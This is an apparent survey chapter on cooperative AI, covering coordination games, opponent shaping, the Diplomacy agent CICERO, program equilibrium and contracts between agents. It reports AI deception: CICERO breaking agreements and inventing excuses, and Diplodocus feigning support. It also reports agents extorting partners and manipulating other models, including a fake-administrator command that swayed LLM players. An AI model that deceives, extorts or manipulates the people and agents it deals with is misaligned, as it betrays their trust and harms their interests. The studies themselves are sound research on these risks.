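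A shared background doesn't help when no convention exists, and models are bad at noticing this. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one costs them 10. Alice can signal for free by switching a light on or leaving it off, or she can pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Without an agreed code, Bob will misread the light half the time, so signalling and guessing earns 0 on average. Removing the wall earns a certain 5. If *p* is the chance that Alice and Bob have the same code in mind, signalling is better only if

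10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 5,

which requires *p* to be above 75%.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 interpreted it as "dog". Gemini had chosen this code despite noting that there was no inherent reason to prefer either one. Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2's rate of removing the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%. The rest of the time, it switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information about the animal.

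More capable models did not reliably do better. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the best strategy. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Hayler and colleagues attribute the failures both to weak reasoning about the partner's beliefs and to not recognising that there was no shared code. The game can't distinguish between these two causes.

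To fix this, they gave every agent the same written principles for coordinating with strangers. The agents then consistently took the safe 5 points. The principles were general and did not specify a code for this game, so rival developers could in theory adopt them in advance, though they would still have to agree on the text.

### Test scores and live partners

In the standard test of theory of mind, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. In 2024 Winnie Street and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched adults on harder stories involving several layers of beliefs about beliefs. But Tomer Ullman had shown in 2023 that small changes to a story could make an earlier model fail. When a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" was transparent, the model still predicted that a person would believe the label.

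Researchers drew opposite conclusions from results like these. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman (2025) argue that this is partly because researchers disagree about whether a model should match human behaviour or the computations that produce it. Behaviour matters more for cooperation, but the computations matter indirectly, because a model that has only learned the usual pattern of theory-of-mind stories may fail with an unusual partner.

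An agent can also predict its partner correctly and still respond badly. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting others) from functional theory of mind (responding rationally to them). A rock-paper-scissors player who correctly predicts "rock" every time but doesn't settle on "paper" has only the literal ability. Many open-source models they tested predicted well but struggled to adapt, even to very simple partners.

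Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, checked whether higher scores on theory-of-mind tests carry over to conversation. They applied four methods that raise these scores, two based on prompts and two on further training, to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. None produced a statistically significant improvement when the models helped simulated users with mathematics, code or documents. GPT-4o improved at emotional support, but further training made Llama worse on safety and ethics. In a study with 100 people, the gains were often too small for users to notice. Both models are now old, and the experiments concerned helping one person rather than dealing with a rival, but the results are still a good reason not to treat test scores as evidence of cooperative skill.

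### Changing what a partner learns

A parent who ignores a tantrum may accept a worse evening now to get better evenings later. The parent is predicting the child, but is also trying to change what the child learns. Opponent shaping applies this idea to learning agents. (The "opponent" can be a partner.)

Suppose Firm A's booking system reacts to what Firm B's did the week before. It holds back with probability *p* if B held back and with probability *q* if B grabbed. Under the payoffs given earlier, holding back costs B 0.5 this week, and A's restraint next week is worth 1.5 to B. If B values next week's payoff as much as this week's, holding back is worthwhile when

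1.5 × (*p* − *q*) > 0.5,

or when *p* − *q* is more than a third. A therefore influences what B learns by choosing *p* and *q*. An ordinary learning agent overlooks this because it treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment.

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method, LOLA, that takes this influence into account. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected long-run payoffs. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a small change raises a payoff fastest. Agent 1 then does three things:

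1. It predicts the partner's next learning step, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂, where η is the size of the step.
2. It estimates its own payoff after that step, which is roughly V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁.
3. It differentiates through the partner's step, working out how a small change in θ₁ would alter Δθ₂, and adjusts θ₁ to steer the partner in a profitable direction.

At the port, this means raising *p* and lowering *q* until B learns to hold back. The extreme, *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, is tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents ended up playing tit-for-tat in 81% of runs, compared with 21% for pairs of ordinary learners.

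The same reasoning also leads to extortion. Suppose A chooses *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0. The difference is still above a third, so B learns to hold back every week. But A holds back only half the time, so B averages 0.25, slightly more than the 0 it would get if both grabbed, while A averages 1.25, more than the 1 it would get from full cooperation. William Press and Freeman Dyson had described strategies of this type in 2012.

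LOLA looks only one learning step ahead and assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, even when the partner also uses LOLA. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which treats each whole game as a single move in a longer game. M-FOS finds by trial and error how to change its partner's behaviour to its own benefit, without needing a model of how the partner learns. It learned to extort ordinary learners but cooperated with copies of itself. The port example suggests why. If both systems use *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0, restraint soon dies out and both get 0. Either could then gain by showing more restraint, because the other's rule rewards it.

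### Shaping among language models

Shaping methods were too expensive for language models until Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler form. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average result in that situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages each action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment adds a term that includes the partner's advantage, A₂, so the weight on an action at time *t* becomes

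A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏA₁(k),

where the sum covers all earlier times *k*, γ discounts distant ones and β sets the strength of the new term. If the agent has been doing well, the sum is positive and training encourages actions that help the partner. If it has been doing badly, training discourages them.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied this to a small Qwen model. They first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy, even in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the models had been more cooperative before training. In another game, two players talk and then divide coins that are worth ten times as much to one player as to the other.

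| Pairing | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained for joint reward, both | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained for joint reward, against greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, both | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, against greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained for joint reward did best together but were easy to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned somewhat less together but were harder to exploit. Larger models without such training can be easy to deceive. A trained agent got GPT-OSS-120B, running with low reasoning effort, to agree that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore take fewer coins.

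The method isn't reliable yet. Two of eight training runs ended with the agents acting greedily, and all three runs with a model from another family broke down. Training also requires access to the partner's advantages. A developer who trains both agents can easily get these, but rival firms would have to share information about their payoffs.

Exploitation is possible without that access. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one small language model to shape another that was still learning. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10, whereas two ordinary learners earned 1 each. The partner would have earned more if neither had ever cooperated. In a stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating but cooperating alone is risky, the same method benefited both players, raising each one's reward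 from 1.30 to 3.96.

Deployed language models usually don't update their weights during a conversation, but they do adapt to what has happened in it. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of adaptation is enough for shaping. Its agents, small sequence models rather than language models, played half their games against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. Nobody told them which they were facing, so they learned to work it out during play and adjust. Adjusting made them vulnerable to extortion, and when two such agents tried to extort each other, both became more cooperative. Agents that knew their partner's identity, or never met the fixed strategies, ended up defecting.

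Companies already train language models on varied tasks, so Weis and colleagues see this as a practical route to cooperation, though it may be harder than that suggests. The agents trained by Piche and colleagues did not learn to cooperate by practising against older versions of the same model without the extra term, perhaps because those versions were too alike. Mutual extortion also produces cooperation only if both sides can extort. An agent that adapts to its partner but can't push back is like Firm B, which holds back every week and earns a quarter of what it would under full cooperation.

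## Communication when interests conflict: the case of CICERO

Asking another agent what it will do is often quicker than working it out from the agent's behaviour, but the agent may lie. Communication is the second capability in the Cooperative AI agenda, and Dafoe and colleagues divided it into four problems.

| Problem | What it involves | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Sharing enough background to interpret a message | Reframed |
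| Bandwidth and latency | Communicating through narrow or slow channels | Reframed |
| Teaching | Passing on skills and knowledge | Continued elsewhere |
| Mixed motives | Communicating honestly when there are reasons to mislead | Sustained |

The common ground agents need depends on what they have to discuss. Scuba divers manage with a few hand signs that each have one precise meaning, while American Sign Language is as ambiguous and open-ended as speech. Channels also differ in bandwidth, the amount of information they carry in a given time, and latency, the delay before a message arrives. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, so Washington and Moscow later installed a hotline. Language models can exchange text faster than people can read it, so keeping messages readable is now a bigger worry than fitting them into a narrow channel.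 The grade for this problem is tentative.

Dafoe and colleagues hoped that programs with superhuman skill at games would teach that skill to people. People have learned from such programs to some extent, but mostly by studying their play. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, David Silver of DeepMind recalls that Go players adopted opening patterns AlphaGo Zero had discovered.

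### When talk is cheap

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't reduce the sender's payoff or bind the sender to anything. Suppose Firm A's booking system can send Firm B's the message "I will hold back this week", and B would hold back if it believed this. Under the payoffs given earlier, B's restraint raises A's payoff by 1.5 whether A holds back or grabs. A therefore has the same reason to send the message either way, so B learns nothing from it. If two players succeed only by pulling the same lever, however, neither gains by lying about which one they will pull.

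Many cases lie between these extremes, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 how much honesty can survive in them. Suppose a firm needs anywhere from 0 to 100 slots, with every number equally likely, and only the firm knows how many. The port authority wants to give it exactly what it needs, but the firm wants 10 more. If the authority trusted exact figures, the firm would inflate them. A vaguer message can still be honest. Let the firm say "few" if it needs fewer than *a* slots and "many" otherwise, and let the authority grant the middle of the range, which is *a*/2 or (*a* + 100)/2. A firm that needs exactly *a* slots must be indifferent between the two messages, so the number it wants has to lie halfway between the two grants:

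*a* + 10 = ½ × [*a*/2 + (*a* + 100)/2], which gives *a* = 30.

The firm then gets 15 slots if it says "few" and 65 if it says "many". It would not use a more detailed code honestly in this case, and if it wanted at least 25 extra slots, its messages would carry no information.

Cheap talk can have more effect when the parties meet repeatedly, because a liar may lose the other's cooperation later. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this with language models, in one case framed as diplomacy between two nations. Each agent could send one short sentence per round and was told that messages were not binding. The messages made play more stable, but not necessarily more cooperative.

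In 2020, much of the research on machine communication concerned how agents could invent their own code. These codes often worked but usually lacked basic features of human language, such as reusable parts that combine into new meanings. Most of this problem has gone away because models already share a language, though some cases still need a new convention, such as the game with the light switch. Honesty is now more important because a fluent agent can also lie convincingly.

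### A game of unenforceable promises

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players control European powers in the years before the First World War. They compete for supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them, a majority, wins outright. Each turn starts with private conversations between pairs of players, and then everyone reveals their orders at the same time. A unit can support an attack by another player's unit, and an attack on a defended province usually needs support. Players therefore depend on promises of help that the rules don't enforce.

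Researchers have built Diplomacy programs since the 1980s, mostly for versions with no conversation or with a simple formal language. CICERO, from Meta, played the full game in English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, published in *Science* in November 2022, described how it worked:

1. It predicted each player's moves from the board and from its conversations with them.
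2. It planned its own moves in response to those predictions.
3. It wrote messages to fit the moves it intended to make and those it wanted from the recipient.
4. It passed the messages through filters and discarded those that failed.

CICERO repeated this process whenever it sent or received a message, then played its latest plan at the end of the turn.

The predictions began with a model trained to imitate people, using 125,261 online games, of which 40,408 included conversation. Pure imitation misses moves that a sensible player would see, so a planning algorithm adjusted the predictions towards moves that served the player's interests. For each player, it looked for the strategy π that maximised

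*u*(π) − λ × D(π, τ),

where *u* is the expected value of the strategy, τ is the strategy of the imitation model and D measures how far π departs from τ. The number λ sets the penalty for departing from human play. If the other players' strategies are fixed, the best choice gives each move *a* a probability proportional to

τ(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ),

where *Q*(*a*) is the value of the move. For example, suppose people attack in 20% of similar positions and defend in the rest, and attacking is worth 0.1 more. The predicted chance of an attack is then about 22% if λ is 1, 40% if λ is 0.1 and 97% if λ is 0.02.

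Bakhtin and colleagues kept the strategies close to human play because an earlier program, trained only against itself, had done badly in games with several people. It had learned to play in ways that human allies did not expect, like the Hanabi agents with their private codes. CICERO used a smaller λ when choosing its own moves, which left it freer to depart from human habits.

The planned moves, which Bakhtin and colleagues called intents, also controlled what CICERO wrote. The researchers labelled each human message in the training data with the moves it implied, and trained a language model to write messages that matched given moves. Experts judged 93% of CICERO's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a version that was given neither the intents nor the state of the board.

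Some filters removed messages that were nonsense or contradicted the plan. Another estimated how each message would change the other players' behaviour and blocked messages that would leave CICERO worse off. Without that filter, a system that wrote honestly about its plans might warn the players it planned to attack.

### What the trial measured

CICERO played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Its opponents did not know they were playing against an AI system. One mentioned a suspicion after a game, but nobody mentioned one in messages during play.

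Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called CICERO "a true breakthrough for cooperative AI". That is doubtful in the sense that Dafoe and colleagues gave the term, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100% and the players as a group can't become better off. Diplomacy tests skills that cooperation needs, but it rewards them when they help some players defeat others, which is close to the danger of exclusion that the agenda described.

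It was also unclear how much conversation contributed to CICERO's success. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) first had copies of CICERO play 180 games against each other. In every game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The messages were either normal, limited to content about moves, or drawn at random from old games. The best kind of message gained a player about 0.2 supply centres over random ones, compared with a gain of 2.8 from playing as France instead of Russia. The true effect of the messages could easily have been zero.

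Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games, each with two to four people and CICERO in the remaining seats. CICERO won 20 of them. The people knew they would face an AI system, and they entered their planned moves before each round of talks. The researchers counted a player as persuaded if the player's final orders included a suggested move that was not in the original plan. They counted a commitment as broken if a player agreed to a move and then did not order it.

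| Sender and recipient | Messages followed by a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO to human | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| Human to CICERO | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |

People persuaded each other about twice as often as CICERO persuaded them. Some of this gap may reflect players' distrust of a machine, since they got better at recognising CICERO as the games went on. CICERO was also hard to persuade. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in the Information Sciences Institute's *Deception, Persuasion and AI* that CICERO succeeded mainly because it was good at choosing moves.

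The figures for broken commitments are less reliable. Only about half of the cases that the software flagged were real, and it missed betrayals of general alliances in which nobody had named a specific move. But both parts of the study suggest that CICERO could negotiate but didn't gain much from it, and won mostly by tactics.

### Honest about the current turn

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that CICERO was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They explained that basing its messages on its real plans made it as honest as possible and helped it coordinate. Andrew Goff, a champion player on the team, said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that CICERO played better when it didn't lie. He said it learned not to volunteer information without a purpose but usually answered direct questions honestly.

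Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, searched Meta's game records and reached a very different conclusion. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone moved there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. In the same game it agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another case, after a ten-minute technical failure, it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

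Park and colleagues called CICERO an expert liar. They define deception as the systematic production of false beliefs to serve some goal other than truth, whether or not it is intended. The transcripts show that CICERO deceived people, but they are selected examples, so they can't show how often. Wongkamjan and colleagues made a rough measurement of how often, and their figures suggest that CICERO broke its word less often than people did.

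Gaps in what Meta's design controlled can explain much of the deception. CICERO's messages described its plan at the moment of writing, but it could drop that plan one message later. Its messages about later turns relied on a model of what human players would do, not on a plan of its own, so it could make long-term promises that it had no plan to keep. Statements that weren't about moves, such as the one about the girlfriend, had no intent behind them. The check for messages that contradicted the plan caught only 65% of them in a small test.

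The filter that protected CICERO's interests produced another kind of deception. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the system, told Dharna and colleagues that CICERO often stopped writing to players once it had decided to attack them, because the filter rejected every honest message. If it tried to work with such a player afterwards, it would often apologise for not seeing their message in time. This excuse was false, and CICERO had presumably learned it from human messages in the training data. Players often accepted it the first time.

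*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that deception emerged because the game penalises players who disclose hostile plans. A game played by Diplodocus, Meta's program for the version of Diplomacy without conversation, supports this. Diplodocus won Zijlstra's trust by repeatedly ordering tactically useless support for Zijlstra's units, then attacked as soon as Zijlstra left a weak spot. Controlling what a system writes would not prevent this kind of deception.

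### Punishing broken agreements

Two weeks after Meta announced CICERO, researchers at DeepMind published *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022), a study of when Diplomacy agents keep their word. Three of the eight people who had written the Cooperative AI agenda worked on it. The agents negotiated through contracts instead of English. Two agents could agree to limit each one's moves for the next turn, such as by promising not to attack each other.

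To choose a contract, each agent simulated what might happen under the options and looked for the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. A contract that raises both players' chances of winning by 4 percentage points (a product of 16) beats one that raises them by 7 and 1 (a product of 7). When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as those that could not. CICERO seemed to gain far less from its messages, probably because these contracts actually restricted what the agents could do.

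Kramár and colleagues then made the contracts non-binding and added agents that broke them whenever this looked profitable. These agents won two to three times as often as those that always kept their word.

They tried two defences. Some agents refused to negotiate with a deviator for the rest of the game, which reduced its advantage. Others punished it by choosing moves that maximised

own chance of winning − α × deviator's chance of winning,

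with α set to 1, so that harming the deviator mattered as much as helping themselves. When most players punished in this way, deviators won less often than the agents that punished them.

Finally, Kramár and colleagues tuned a deviator to do as well as possible against six punishing agents. It waited to break a contract until it had a lot to gain and the others had little power left to retaliate. It kept at least 99.7% of its contracts, and in games where it broke one, it typically did so more than four-fifths of the way through. It won only 1 to 2% more often than the others.

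Punishment therefore made almost all the agents' promises truthful without giving any of them a preference for honesty. But the arrangement isn't fully stable. Punishing others puts the punisher at a disadvantage, so agents might learn to leave it to others. An agent that expects a game to end also has less reason to keep its word near the end, as the haulage firms did in week ten.

CICERO had no comparable strategy for protecting its trust in others. It considered how a conversation would affect the current turn, but not a relationship over the whole game. In the games run by Wongkamjan and colleagues, human players marked about 5% of their messages to CICERO as lies, compared with about 2% of their messages to each other. The researchers thought people lied to CICERO more because these players believed it did not hold grudges.

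### Language models at the board

Meta released CICERO's code and models and hoped that similar technology would one day negotiate on people's behalf. Other researchers have since used CICERO mainly as a test subject or a tool. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), for instance, compares the moves a player proposes with the moves CICERO predicts and treats a mismatch as a possible sign of deception.

General language models can now play full games of Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave them a written description of the board and a list of legal moves. Each model played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open-weight model. Larger models generally scored higher, but 6 to 14% of the models' orders were invalid. Devstral-Small itself won 3 of 10 games as France with basic instructions and 9 of 10 when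 told to play aggressively. The opponents were weak, so these results don't show how the models would do against the people CICERO faced.

Conversation sometimes made strong models play worse. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1 ended with far fewer supply centres when it could negotiate, though DeepSeek-R1 did not decline much. Duffy and colleagues found that o3 clearly outscored Kimi-K2 without conversation but not with it. They suggested that o3 may have lost ground because its good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to attack them, but with so few games this is only a guess.

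Duffy and colleagues also tested persuasion. They set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and had various models play Turkey and try to win them over. Mistral-Small, another small model, played the other powers. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A command from a fake administrator won over about as many powers as the best of these methods and shifted their allegiance more than twice as far. This kind of deception hardly existed for older agents with formal protocols, because it relies on language models treating some text as instructions.

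All these models are now old. In 2026 researchers used Diplomacy more to study other questions than to rank models. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) had seven Claude Opus 4.6 agents play a version set in ancient China. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) tested machine translation in Welfare Diplomacy, a variant from 2023. Players in this variant earn points each year for every supply centre they hold beyond their number of units, and there is no single winner. Everyone can therefore gain by disarming together, so the variant tests joint welfare better than the original game does.

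### What a listener can know

CICERO largely showed that a machine could negotiate with people in ordinary language. It exchanged an average of 292 messages per game, and people who didn't know it was a machine treated it as another player. Language models have since made that ability common. The case added little to research on teaching, and bandwidth hardly limited communication.

CICERO did much less to solve the problem of honesty. Meta's researchers could compare its messages with its intents, but its opponents could not. In the games run by Wongkamjan and colleagues, people suspected that 14% of CICERO's messages were lies, compared with 7% of messages from other people, even though CICERO appeared to break its commitments only about half as often as they did. An honest system gains little from its honesty if nobody can check it, and Diplomacy players could check a promise only after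 relying on it.

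## Commitment

Two agents can understand each other perfectly, never lie, and still fail to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, more information does not help, because each player still gains by defecting. Dafoe and colleagues therefore made commitment the third capability in their agenda. They cited political scientists who argue that rational parties fail to cooperate only when they lack information or cannot commit.

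The agenda distinguishes unilateral commitments, which one party can make alone, from multilateral ones, which need the consent of several. Either kind can be unconditional or depend on what others do. A unilateral, unconditional commitment is the easiest to make because it requires only an action that is hard to reverse. For example, a large firm that adopts a technical standard can lead smaller firms to adopt it too. But a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who promises to cooperate unconditionally is easy to exploit. A conditional promise, like the one suggested for the port, works better because it leaves the other player to choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

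Believable conditional promises are hard to make alone, so most are probably multilateral, like legal contracts. Several unilateral promises can also add up to a joint one. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, for example, US states promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have promised the same.

Dafoe and colleagues listed four devices that can make a commitment credible. Reputation gives an agent something to lose, though it depends on institutions that keep shared records. Delegation gives the decision to a trusted third party. Contracts specify what each party owes. Trusted hardware can produce tamper-proof recordings. Clifton's agenda added the problem of threats.

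| Problem | What it involves | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment between programs | Programs that read each other's code before acting | Sustained |
| Delegation | Mediators that act for everyone who trusts them | Reframed |
| Contracts | Agreements that change what each action pays | Reframed |
| Trusted hardware | Devices that their owners cannot secretly alter | Continued elsewhere |
| Threats | Keeping commitments from causing destructive conflict | Sustained |

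The grade for hardware is tentative. Security engineers were already developing it for other purposes.

### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz's 2004 idea of program equilibrium shows how software could make a conditional promise. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

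Each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it acts. Both submit the same program: "If the other program's code is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The two programs match, so each player gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, even though they play only once and cannot retaliate later.

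Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this equilibrium is very brittle. If B's programmer adds a single space, the programs no longer match and both players get 1, although both wanted to cooperate. Programs written separately by different companies would almost never match.

A program called FairBot looks instead for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots can cooperate even if their code differs, but searching for proofs about complicated software is rarely practical.

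Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed running the other program to see what it does. Two programs that simply ran each other would never finish, so each one cooperates without looking with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent and copies the result. The chain of simulations ends when one program cooperates without looking, and all the others copy it. With ε = 0.05, this takes 20 runs on average. If B submits a program that always defects, A's program still cooperates 5% of the time, so B expects

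0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2,

which is far less than 3. With these payoffs, no program earns B more than 3 as long as ε is at most a third.

This method treats programs the same if they behave the same, however they are written. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) showed that the method also cooperates with FairBot, so the players don't have to choose the same method in advance. One weakness, discussed in AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely exploit such a program.

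The approach in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) requires less access. Each player sees only a measure of how much the two programs differ, and cooperates if the difference is below a threshold. The measure has to be hard to fool, since a program could copy its partner in everything except the final decision to defect. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) models similarity as a probability *b* that the other player would make the same switch. A player who switches from cooperating to defecting then expects

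*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 5,

which is less than 3 if *b* is above a half. But the paper also proves that some games have no stable outcome of this kind for any *b* between 0 and 1.

Reading another agent's code doesn't help if the important facts aren't in the code. Suppose two firms dispute a market worth 10, and a legal fight would cost each of them 2. Firm A knows whether its chance of winning is 80% (strong) or 20% (weak), but Firm B thinks both are equally likely. A strong A expects to gain 6 from fighting, and a weak A expects 0. If B offers A 6, A always accepts and B keeps 4. If B offers nothing, a weak A gives up and a strong A fights, which gives B 5 on average. B therefore offers nothing, and half the time the firms fight and lose a combined 4 in legal costs.

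A strong A could avoid this by showing B its evidence, but B might use the evidence to win the case. In 2022 Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proposed conditional disclosure, in which A's program reveals the evidence only if B's code guarantees that B will use it to settle. B then offers 6 to a strong A and nothing to a weak one, and gets 7 on average.

### Language models as programmers

Researchers studied program equilibrium mostly in theory until language models could read and write code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposed using these models as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs, which avoids the need for exact proofs.

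Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand such programs. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code.

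Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds. An agent could study its opponent's previous program, and its own program could read the opponent's current one. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score, cooperative agents had to do so without deception, and deceptive agents could deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents. In a simulated population where successful types spread, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a harder coin-collecting game, the plain score-maximisers won.

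This is weak evidence for program equilibrium itself. The programs played ten rounds at a time, so they could reward and punish each other without reading each other's code. They relied on code-reading much less after the first stage, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat.

### Contracts that change the payoffs

A contract can make cooperation worthwhile without either player reading the other's code. Suppose A and B agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 3. The defector's payoff falls from 5 to 2, and the cooperator's rises from 0 to 3. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. Any payment above 2 would have this effect.

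In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) added contracts like this to multi-agent reinforcement learning. They proved that if agents can see the full state of the game and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total payoff. (In such an equilibrium, no player could gain by changing strategy at any point in the game.) Program equilibrium gives a weaker guarantee, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

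The highest total can still be split very unequally. If A can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can propose that both cooperate and that B pay A almost 2. A then gets almost 5, and B accepts because it still gets slightly more than the 1 it would get without a contract.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other devices. Six versions of language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played four social dilemmas with instructions to maximise their own points. When the device was a contract or a mediator, each model proposed one, the models voted, and they then decided whether to use the winner. In the table, 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which more successful models replace less successful ones.

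| Device | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, with detailed histories | 23% | Not measured |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a device, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Selection slightly increased defection when there was no device, but greatly increased cooperation when there was one. Cooperation therefore did not depend on the models being kind. The test software enforced every contract perfectly, so the results show that models can design and use enforceable agreements, but not that they would keep promises without enforcement.

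*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) also let models break promises. Two copies of a model crossed a board of red and blue squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One copy had red chips but no blue ones, and the other had blue but no red. They could promise to supply chips for each other's later steps. On average, the models broke 32% of these promises. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%.

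The models could also negotiate binding contracts before they started. When the contract was turned into code that ran automatically, the pair's average reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. A contract in ordinary language, which another model interpreted at each step, could leave the players worse off than no contract. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a code contract and 46% with an ordinary-language one. Both kinds of contract covered too few squares for the players to finish, so they still had to trade. With ordinary-language contracts they proposed half as many trades, often because they wrongly thought the contract was enough.

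### Deflecting threats

The devices that make promises believable also make threats believable, and threats were a central concern of Clifton's agenda. Suppose that before B chooses, A can publish a program that it cannot change. The program cooperates 40% of the time if B cooperates, and never if B defects. B expects 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. A then expects 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, and that includes this one.

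B would like to publish such a program first. If both sides rush to commit, they may bind themselves to incompatible demands and then have to carry out their threats. Clifton's agenda therefore also covered ways to make bargaining failures less harmful.

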